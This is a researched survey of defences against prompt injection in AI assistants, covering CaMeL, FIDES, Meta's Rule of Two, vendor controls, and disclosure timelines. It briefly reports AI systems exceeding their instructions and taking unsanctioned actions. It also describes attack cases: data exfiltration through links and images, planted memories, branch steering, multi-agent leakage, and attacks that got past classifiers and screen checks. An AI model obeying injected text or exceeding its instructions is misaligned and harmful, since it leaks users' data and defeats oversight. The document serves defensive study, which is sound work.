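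CaMeL deals with this by attaching tags to every value, called capabilities, the term Hardy used in his solution to the confused deputy problem. The tags record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The interpreter also tracks which values it derived from which others, so if the notes are untrusted, the address taken from them is untrusted too. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A typical policy always allows the assistant to fetch the notes but lets it send mail only to a trusted recipient. The interpreter therefore stops at the last line, and the assistant can ask the user about the unfamiliar address.

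The policy cannot verify that the address is Bob's. If the notes gave his correct address but he was not one of the user's trusted contacts, the user would get the same question. A policy that checked only the contact list would also accept a false address that belonged to another contact. A stricter policy could use the reader tags to check that the recipient is allowed to read this document.

The attacker can also change the title so that Bob receives the wrong file. A policy that only checks whether the recipient may read the file will not prevent this if Bob may read the substitute.

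### Labels in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES relies on the same separation but lets the planning model choose one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two labels that the software attaches to data. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, x and y, the readers of the result are

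readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one email, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Policies use these labels in two main ways. An integrity rule allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. A confidentiality rule allows the assistant to send data only to people who may already read it. Under a confidentiality rule, an injection might still cause the assistant to send a message, but not to reveal anything to someone who wasn't entitled to see it.

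FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model, as CaMeL does, but its planner, unlike CaMeL's, can open a hidden item if it cannot continue otherwise. Everything the planner decides afterwards counts as untrusted, so the integrity rule blocks many of its tools.

Restricting the quarantined model's answers can avoid this. Suppose the user asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only "yes" or "no". The planner sees only that word and, if it is "yes", has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into a hidden value, which goes straight to the calendar. A hostile email could cause a false event but could not make the planner do anything else. The policy must still allow the one-word answer to influence the planner, because the strictest integrity rule would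 block the event.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Without protection, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding the text cut this to 21, and adding the policy checks cut it to zero. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes, which the researchers dismissed after inspecting them.)

The paper also reports that FIDES completed more tasks than a basic planner subject to the same policy checks, averaging 50% against 42% across the four task groups. Without those checks, the basic planner was unprotected but completed 84%, 34 percentage points more than FIDES. With the stronger reasoning model o1, FIDES's lead over the basic planner with checks grew from 8 to 16 points.

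### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL and FIDES both guarantee that every tool call they run satisfies its policy, and CaMeL also guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a tool call to the plan. These guarantees hold even if the quarantined model obeys every hostile instruction it reads. No trained model or classifier can offer a guarantee this strong. The guarantees do depend on assumptions, however. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists the user, the planning model and the tools as trusted, and says the labels and policies must be correct.

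CaMeL assumes that tools are honest, so it doesn't protect against cases like postmark-mcp, the email tool that secretly copied messages to its developer. CaMeL would have checked the recipient the user intended, approved the call and passed the message to the tool.

The designs also do not guarantee that content is accurate. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The assistant then sends the empty summary to the right person, and the policy allows this unless it also requires the content itself to come from a trusted source. That requirement would rule out summarizing incoming mail.

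A mistaken policy can leave a gap without anyone noticing. *The Same Zero* (2026) gives an example from another system that checks tool calls. Its developers had listed only singular names for the fields that might name a recipient, but AgentDojo's mail tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". The check therefore missed the fields that determined who would receive the mail. The developers have since extended the list.

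Information can also leak through what the assistant does, even if no private text leaves. If a plan opens a travel site only when the user's calendar is empty next week, the site's operator can infer from the visit that the week is free. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers data that the assistant passes directly to a tool but not inferences from which tools it used, or in what order. They chose it because preventing such inferences would mean forbidding almost all outside contact once the assistant had read something private. The proof also doesn't cover leaks through the timing and size of network messages, which the Whisper Leak researchers exploited.

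The basic version of FIDES checks policies before tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless, though Costa and colleagues note that developers can check replies as well. EchoLeak sent data out through an image in a reply, so a product that displays images or links from outside sites would need that additional check.

Finally, the software has to enforce the rules it claims to. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python makes this difficult because features such as error handling can change what a program does in ways that are hard to analyse in advance. The concern is practical, since the ReLeak researchers broke out of Microsoft's sandbox, which is also a conventional software barrier.

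### The cost in completed tasks

Papers disagree about how useful CaMeL is. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance on AgentDojo as "comparable". But in a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%), although none of 629 attacks succeeded. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same completion rate and found that CaMeL used more tokens than any other system it was compared with. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that unprotected assistants completed 73% to 89% of the same 97 tasks with four of five models.

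Both reruns appeared in papers that propose competing systems, and it is easy to test CaMeL unfairly by accident. Its planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output, so it needs a full description of what each tool returns. AgentDojo does not supply these descriptions, and a test without them would underestimate CaMeL, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to write their own.

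CaMeL reduces task completion less when the model is better. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for groups of cooperating agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They turned off the data policies, so these figures measure only the effect of planning in advance.

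Policies also block some legitimate tasks. With them on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking runs (37.5%) in tests for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which attributes the low figure to rules so strict that many tasks became impossible. Costa and colleagues found the reason when they examined the failures of FIDES. Many banking tasks tell the assistant to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill, which the integrity rule is meant to prevent. This is an example of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's objection that a useful assistant has to act on some of what it reads.

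When an action would break a security policy, the assistant can ask the user for approval instead of refusing. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of AgentDojo tasks and needed about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37. With o3-mini and no approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% and FIDES 50.1%.

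Part of the saving comes from letting the user approve a text instead of each action. If a trustworthy email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once rather than answer ten questions. But a user who wrongly approves a hostile email removes the protection from everything that follows. The experiment does not measure this danger, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would always refuse harmful actions.

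Other developers accept a small failure rate to keep the assistant useful. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that refuses a suspicious action, tells the model it has done so, and lets it continue with the user's request. On AgentDojo, the system cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7% and completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% for the unprotected agent. On more open-ended tasks, completion under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. This design may suit an assistant that handles holiday bookings better than CaMeL does, but a 2.7% success rate against a fixed set of attacks is not very reassuring for one that handles medical records.

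The work of writing policies is harder to measure. Somebody must decide who may receive what through each tool, and revise those decisions as tools and staff change. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he struggles with such rules himself and is nervous about leaving them to users. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL is also limited by checking one call at a time, so a plan that is bound to break a rule at its last step will still run all the earlier ones. Their extension checks the whole plan before it starts and has the model repair it if necessary.

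### Assistants that use a screen or other assistants

CaMeL's fixed plan suits tools with clear functions, such as "send email". Planning is harder for an assistant that operates a computer by looking at the screen, because it must plan every click without knowing what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write long programs with alternatives for each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie pop-up. The average plan had 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and about half of its steps were alternatives not used in a given run.

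The paper reports that this design kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. That figure is for 109 tasks, apparently the ones Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, and it counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt the figure was 28%, which is more relevant to a user who runs a task only once.

CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it resent the full history to the planning model at every step. Planning in advance therefore uses far fewer tokens when the task allows it.

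An attacker could still exploit the alternatives in the plan. If the plan includes closing a cookie pop-up, a fake pop-up in an advertisement can lead the assistant to click through to the attacker's site. In this attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker chooses which of the planned steps the assistant takes, without adding a new one. A policy cannot easily prevent this, because a click at a certain point on the screen might close a window or send a payment. The researchers tried checking the page's code and asking a second model to confirm what was on the screen, but their attacks got past both defenses.

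Protection can also fail when one assistant gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The first agent fetched the records from a database containing planted instructions, which did not affect its plan. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the entire request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

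Their remedy is to send the instruction and the data separately, so that the receiving agent's planner sees only the instruction. In their tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separated messages. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, which suggests that the attacks were weak and that the perfect result is less impressive than it looks. The better evidence for the new design is that it closes the route used by every attack that got past CaMeL on each agent.

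### Narrower assistants

Developers who don't need a general assistant can use simpler designs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with current models. They propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. Their six patterns achieve this to different degrees:

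| Pattern | How it works | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The assistant can do only what is on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Hostile text can change what those calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | A hostile document can get itself misclassified |
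| Dual model | One model plans and another reads | Hostile text can change the hidden values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Hostile text can change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Text in the material that stays can still affect the reply |

An assistant might be asked to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent reads all the files together, so instructions in one hostile file can make it send others to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. The hostile file could still be misclassified as an invoice, but it can't affect the other files or the recipient.

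This works because the developer knows the task in advance. An assistant that accepts any request cannot offer the same protection without limiting what users can ask for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three of the patterns suitable for a mail and calendar assistant: plan-then-execute, dual model and code-then-execute. If such an assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss, hostile text in a calendar entry can still alter the schedule that is sent, though it cannot change the recipient.

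### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test that developers can apply without building a special interpreter. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

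An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as human approval. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers harmful changes, such as deleted files, as well as theft.

Meta applies it to an email assistant in three ways. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no private data, which removes B. Finally, it could send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. Removing B makes a mail assistant useless to its owner, so the choice is between removing A and restricting C.

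Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, objects that the rule limits what agents can do, and that relying on human approval shifts the burden to users, "which we know fails". Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that approval does not suit an assistant that works in the background.

The presentation was also too reassuring in places. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's article, describes a diagram that labels any combination of two properties "Safe", but Meta's list of limitations includes misinformation in a response. Messages from trusted senders can also carry attacks if an attacker takes over a friend's account or the friend forwards a hostile message.

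The rule's reliance on sessions is also a problem for assistants with persistent memory. Meta treats a new session, with an empty context window, as a fresh start, but such an assistant may load notes it saved while reading a hostile page in an earlier session. Its developer would have to count the memory as untrustworthy input or keep outside text out of it.

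## Controls in shipped products

An assistant that manages mail, or browses while logged in to its user's accounts, usually has all three properties in Meta's rule. Vendors seldom remove any of them completely, because customers would lose much of what they pay for. Instead, they partly restrict each one. The controls act at different stages of an attack. Hostile text must reach the assistant (exposure), the assistant must be able to obtain private data (access), and the data must get out (sending). Surveillance also requires the attacker's influence to last into later conversations (persistence).

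### Permissions and official advice

Narrow permissions mainly limit what the assistant can access. If a connector can open only one folder, a fooled assistant can't pass on the rest of the drive. As with OWASP's read-only mailbox, the outside service enforces the limit. This is less convenient for the user, because the assistant will fail at some tasks until somebody grants more access.

Official advice in 2026 has concentrated on this control. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Its examples of excessive access include a calendar bot that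 can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. OWASP's higher ranking of excessive agency in 2026 reflects the same concern.

The agencies also describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with access to finance systems, email and contracts. Its owner checks these permissions only once, when the agent goes into service. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses gains all of the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments. The real theft through Salesloft's chatbot also depended on broad access that the product already had.

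Short-lived credentials limit how long an assistant's access lasts. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time. CyberMaterial adds that the centre recommends temporary credentials that the organisation can revoke when a task ends. A stolen credential is useless once it expires, but an injection takes effect while the assistant is working and its credentials are still valid. An assistant that monitors an inbox all day needs access throughout that time.

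The centre published further advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and will replace this interim advice with formal guidance.

Taken literally, the joint guidance rules out an assistant that reads a whole mailbox, since almost every mailbox contains something sensitive. That restriction may be reasonable for the governments and infrastructure operators among its intended readers. Most companies that have already connected an assistant to their mail are unlikely to disconnect it, so they need controls that work at later stages.

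### Links, images and code

In most of the demonstrations, private data left the system as part of a web address. Microsoft's list of approved sites failed to stop this in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why such lists are weak. A trusted site may redirect the visitor to another site, and a list strict enough to prevent this would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

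Before ChatGPT opens a page or loads an image, OpenAI's software checks whether the exact address, rather than the site, is in a record of public web addresses. A separate program compiles this record, much as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations. If the address is in the record, ChatGPT can load it automatically, because an address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, ChatGPT must try another site or show the user a warning. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar rule for addresses that Google's browser assistant generates.

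This control interrupts the sending of data, and it can work even when an attack has completely fooled the model. However, it produces extra warnings. Some site owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT then requires confirmation for every link to them. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a car search whose link reveals that the user lives in London. The user may well want to share that with the site, but the software can't determine this, so it requires confirmation. The check also covers only what the address discloses, so a page that passes it may still contain hostile instructions.

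In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that most of the attacks it knew of failed because the model refused, and that its Safe Url check dealt with the rest. It gave no overall rate for either defense, but reported that one attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers found in 2025 worked in 50% of tests.

Programs that an assistant writes need a separate limit because they can contact other computers directly. In Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, the user can keep internet access off or allow only chosen sites and types of request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the internet access setting carries an "Elevated Risk" label, which the company will remove when it judges the safeguards good enough. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that when programs are isolated, each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires the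 network breaks the isolation. ReLeak showed that the isolation barrier can also have flaws.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt asks the user to allow a risky step, such as sending a message, before the assistant takes it. The prompt protects only users who read it. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of its requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

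To test whether people notice harmful approval requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Refusals fell with fatigue, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

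The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so people may be more careful with their own files. An email to an unfamiliar address is also easier to judge than a line of code. But Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some users probably rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people read a request more carefully when it is rare and covers something they care about.

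Anthropic's solution was "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews the assistant's proposed actions so that the user doesn't have to. The classifier sees those actions and the user's messages, but not the files or pages that the assistant has read, so hostile text in them can't influence it directly. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Anthropic has an interest in this result, since customers get more from an assistant that works without interruption. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic conceded when it reported those tests that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

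The company also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without extra safeguards, which would be about two of 2,160 attempts, so the test shows little about how much the classifier helps. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence for automatic review, because Codex's version cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

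Auto mode became the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that it would also become the default in most Claude apps. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Memory and logs

ChatGPT and Copilot let users view and delete what the assistant remembers. Users can therefore stop a planted note from affecting later conversations, but only if they look and recognise it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) summarises stronger measures from OWASP's newer list of risks for AI agents. The software should check everything before saving it, record where it came from, and give less weight to doubtful sources when it retrieves memories. It should also keep sessions separate and be able to restore an earlier state.

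A record of where each note came from would help users most. "Prefers this accounting firm" looks less harmless if the entry shows it came from the firm's own web page. Restoring the assistant's memory to an earlier state is useful when someone finds one false note and can't tell which others were added with it, but it also removes any genuine notes saved since. These are recommendations, not test results, but Torres and colleagues found that similar checks sharply reduced the success of planted memories.

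Logs help an organisation discover a theft and work out what it lost, but they don't block anything. OpenAI offers administrators of eligible Enterprise and Edu accounts records of which apps people used, what data they shared and which sources they connected. The drawback is that employers can see how their employees use the assistant.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that logs can be misleading when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, because they show the agent using permissions it really has. An investigator would also need to know what the user had asked for and what the assistant had just read. Some actions may leave no useful record, as Varonis found when it planted a memory in Copilot.

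### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations with people at high risk, such as executives and security teams, and began offering it to personal accounts in June. The mode mainly restricts the ways data can be sent to an attacker. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no request to an attacker's server. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the other restrictions. Deep research and agent mode are off, ChatGPT can't download files, and it may not show images in ordinary replies. Users can't allow code in Canvas, ChatGPT's writing and coding workspace, to use the network.

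With the mode on, search results may be old or missing, and shopping agents and connected financial accounts don't work. These are large losses for anyone who uses ChatGPT to research current events or complete tasks online. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users. A person with a hostile former partner may need it as much as an executive does, but is less likely to have a security team to recommend it.

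Connected apps are the main gap in the mode's protections. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In managed workplace accounts, the administrator chooses which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises against using untrusted apps, and against letting trusted apps write anywhere an outsider might see the result. It rates reading data through a trusted app as medium risk, because an attacker could then steal that data by another route.

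Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory, file uploads or Codex's network access. A hostile file can still distort an answer, and a memory planted earlier remains. OpenAI's two pages on the mode give no test results, so the argument for it is based on its design, which should block the routes used in SpAIware and ZombieAgent. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents all data theft, and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks.

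### Four browser assistants

Browser assistants need most of these controls at once, because they read pages from anyone and can act on sites where the user is logged in. Vendors have published different designs:

| Assistant | Training and checks by models | Limits in software | When the user must approve | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Training against an automated attacker; monitoring | Link check; optional logged-out mode | Consequential actions, such as purchases and emails | OpenAI: unlikely ever to be fully "solved" |
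| Gemini in Chrome | A classifier for pages and a separate model for actions | Limits on sites; public-address check | Banking and medical sites, saved passwords, payments, messages | Google: the classifier can't flag everything |
| Claude in Chrome | Classifiers for pages and actions | Blocked sites; administrators' site lists | Financial sites and some high-risk actions; every action if the user chooses | Anthropic: "The risk is not zero" |
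| Comet | Scanning of web content | Restricted tool permissions | Sensitive actions, according to Perplexity | Adapted attacks often succeeded in its researchers' tests |

OpenAI's automated attacker tests an injection on a simulated assistant and uses a record of the assistant's reasoning to revise the attack before using it. In one case, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email led the assistant to send the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI trains its browser agent, Atlas, on such cases. It also recommends logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't need the user's accounts, which keeps much of the user's private data out of the assistant's reach.

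Google put more of its protection outside the main model. For each task, Chrome decides which sites are relevant. The full design has one list of sites that the assistant may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. These limits should stop an attack like Brave's on Comet, which crossed from Reddit into Gmail. The version Google first shipped had only the list of sites where the assistant may read, click and type. A separate model also reviews each action without seeing the raw web page. Parker says the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this review, but it lacks CaMeL's guarantee because a model still makes the decision.

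Anthropic publishes an attack success rate for its finished product. In November 2025 it wrote that even a 1% rate was a "meaningful risk". Its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* now reports a rate below 0.08% in internal tests with Claude Opus 4.8. These tests combine attack techniques already known to work, and Anthropic warns that new ones could still succeed. It advises against using the assistant for medical information, legal documents, financial accounts or work accounts with sensitive company data. This advice covers many common uses of a browser and is close to the agencies' advice on "non-sensitive tasks".

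Accounts conflict on whether Comet asks for confirmation before sensitive actions. CIOL's *Perplexity Introduces BrowseSafe to Secure AI Browsing from Hidden Threats* says it does, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, reports that Comet continues without such approvals once it has started. The Index also found no documented outside testing, although Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned before launch, in which the testers extracted private information from Gmail.

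Perplexity has since published unusually detailed evidence of attacks on browser assistants. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected suspicious pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A panel of three models judged that 58,036 of about 1.09 million candidate pages contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. This shows that hostile or manipulative instructions regularly reach assistants in real use. The rate is unknown because the paper does not report how many pages the agent read in total, and the paper does not show that any user lost data.

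The researchers turned many of these pages into a test, pairing each with a clean copy. GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring general model, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% but, judging from its accuracy, missed about a fifth of the attacks. A small detector trained on similar pairs did better, with false-alarm rates from 1.35% to 7.4% depending on the page format. Even at the lowest rate, an assistant that reads 100 clean pages a day would raise more than one false alarm daily on average.

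Some models detected an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while doing a task. Most of the original attacks failed against the agents tested, but the average success rate reached 78.79% when software revised the attacks in response to each agent's behaviour.

### Controls by stage

A dash means that the control does little at that stage.

| Control | Exposure | Access | Sending | Persistence |
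|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | — | Limit the data within reach | Read-only access blocks sending from that account | — |
| Short-lived credentials | — | End access after the task | — | Limit how long a stolen key works |
| Content classifiers | Flag some hostile text | — | — | May catch text before it enters memory |
| Browser site limits | Hide content from unrelated sites | Keep the assistant out of unrelated accounts | Limit where it can type | — |
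| Link and image checks | — | — | Block or query unfamiliar addresses | — |
| Network limits on code | — | — | Block unapproved destinations | — |
| Approval prompts | — | Can stop a visit to a sensitive site | Can stop a message or payment | — |
| Review of actions by a classifier | — | Can stop a search for passwords | Can stop an unauthorised transfer | — |
| Editable memory | — | — | — | Lets the user remove a planted note |
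| Searchable logs | — | Show which sources the assistant used | Help to trace lost data | Can reveal repeated misuse |
| Lockdown Mode | Stored pages and uploads can still be hostile | Restricts some apps | Blocks most web routes | Leaves memory unchanged |

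## Reporting flaws: procedure, published timelines and disputed rules

Vendors added several of these controls only after an outsider showed them a flaw. Google, for example, began asking users to approve more actions after Nassi and colleagues reported the calendar attack. People who find such flaws usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the vendor and publish it after a fix or an agreed deadline. Security researchers developed this practice for ordinary software, and it suits AI assistants less well.

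### From private report to publication

A typical case has eight steps, some of which overlap:

1. Private report: the finder sends the vendor a description of the flaw and instructions for reproducing it. Many vendors use a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to receive and sort reports.
2. Reproduction: the vendor, or the company acting for it, repeats the attack to confirm that it works.
3. Severity rating: the vendor judges how much harm the flaw could do, usually on the CVSS scale, and decides how urgently to act.
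4. Fix: the vendor's engineers change the product, and the finder often tests the change.
5. Deadline: the finder tells the vendor how long they will wait before publishing, normally counting from the day of the report. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45.
6. CVE number: an authorised body, often the vendor itself, reserves a number in the public catalogue and completes the record later.
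7. Publication: the vendor issues a notice and the finder publishes an account, ideally on the same day.
8. Credit: the notice names the finder, and the vendor may pay a reward called a bug bounty.

The deadline gives the vendor time to repair the flaw before publication, when attackers could use it. It also puts pressure on slow vendors, since someone less scrupulous might discover the same flaw while it remains unrepaired. These deadlines have no legal force, and finders often extend them for a vendor that is making progress.

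Even reporting a flaw privately can be difficult. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, describes a way to plant and extract ChatGPT's memories through comments on popular websites. Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and got an automatic reply that referred it to Bugcrowd. A week later OpenAI asked for the technical details of the "support ticket", and Tenable had to explain again that it was reporting a vulnerability. The advisory lists no fix.

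Someone who finds a flaw but cannot reach the vendor can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC published a notice about The Librarian, an assistant that manages mail, calendars and documents through services such as Gmail. Flaws in the assistant's tools gave users access to the vendor's administrative console and let them probe its internal network. According to the notice, the vendor fixed all the flaws and retired the tools.

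Severity ratings also cause disagreements. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026), the US National Vulnerability Database scored SearchLeak higher than Microsoft did because it assessed the attack as needing no user action, although Varonis's demonstration needed a click.

### How AI assistants complicate the procedure

An ordinary software flaw usually works every time under the same conditions. An injection may work in one run and fail in the next, which makes both reproduction and retesting harder. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing *k* failures in a row is

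(1 − p)ᵏ

If an attack works one time in ten, a tester who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing no success and may reject a valid report. After a repair, the tester would see 20 failures in a row 12% of the time even if the repair had done nothing. The tester needs 29 consecutive failures to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 for an attack that works one time in a hundred.

The model can also change while a report is open. Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that the hostile text in his SpAIware demonstration stopped working in July 2024, a month after he reported the attack. He found another version that worked, but a tester with only the original text could have concluded that OpenAI had solved the problem.

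Vendors make most fixes on their own servers, which protects every user at once and avoids the weeks or years in which some people still run an old version. But outsiders have no version number to check, and the vendor can change or withdraw the fix without telling anyone. SpAIware was an exception because the missing check belonged in the Mac app, so users had to install an update.

Fixing a flaw on the vendor's own servers also leaves less reason to publish a CVE, because the catalogue mainly served to tell customers what to install. In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to do. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* describes the EchoLeak notice as published only for transparency. Other vendors need not do the same, so CVE counts are a poor way to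 compare the safety of hosted assistants.

One flaw may affect many vendors, since they build similar products on models with the same weakness. The finder must then decide whether to tell all of them, as McDonald and Bar Or tried to do with Whisper Leak. Telling only one vendor is easier, but the other vendors then learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers, when it is published.

Finally, a vendor can truthfully list an attack as "fixed" in a timeline while the underlying weakness remains, because the word means only that the vendor blocked the attack the finder demonstrated. For example, Radware found ShadowLeak, in which a hostile email led ChatGPT's research agent to send out data from the user's mailbox. OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak by early August 2025, and Radware reported ZombieAgent the following month.

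### Published timelines

| Case | Reported | Fixed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpAIware (ChatGPT) | May 2024, planted memories only; June 2024, full data theft | September 2024 | 20 September 2024 |
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | January 2025 | May 2025, after a first attempt in April | 11 June 2025 |
| Calendar attack (Gemini) | 22 February 2025 | Before publication; exact date not public | August 2025 |
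| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | 18 June 2025 | By early August 2025 | September 2025 |
| Brave's attack (Comet) | July 2025 | Not completely fixed at publication | August 2025 |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | January 2026 |
| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal) | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Adversa's attack (Grok) | 3 June 2026 | Still working on 19 August 2026 | August 2026 |
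| ReLeak, code (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |

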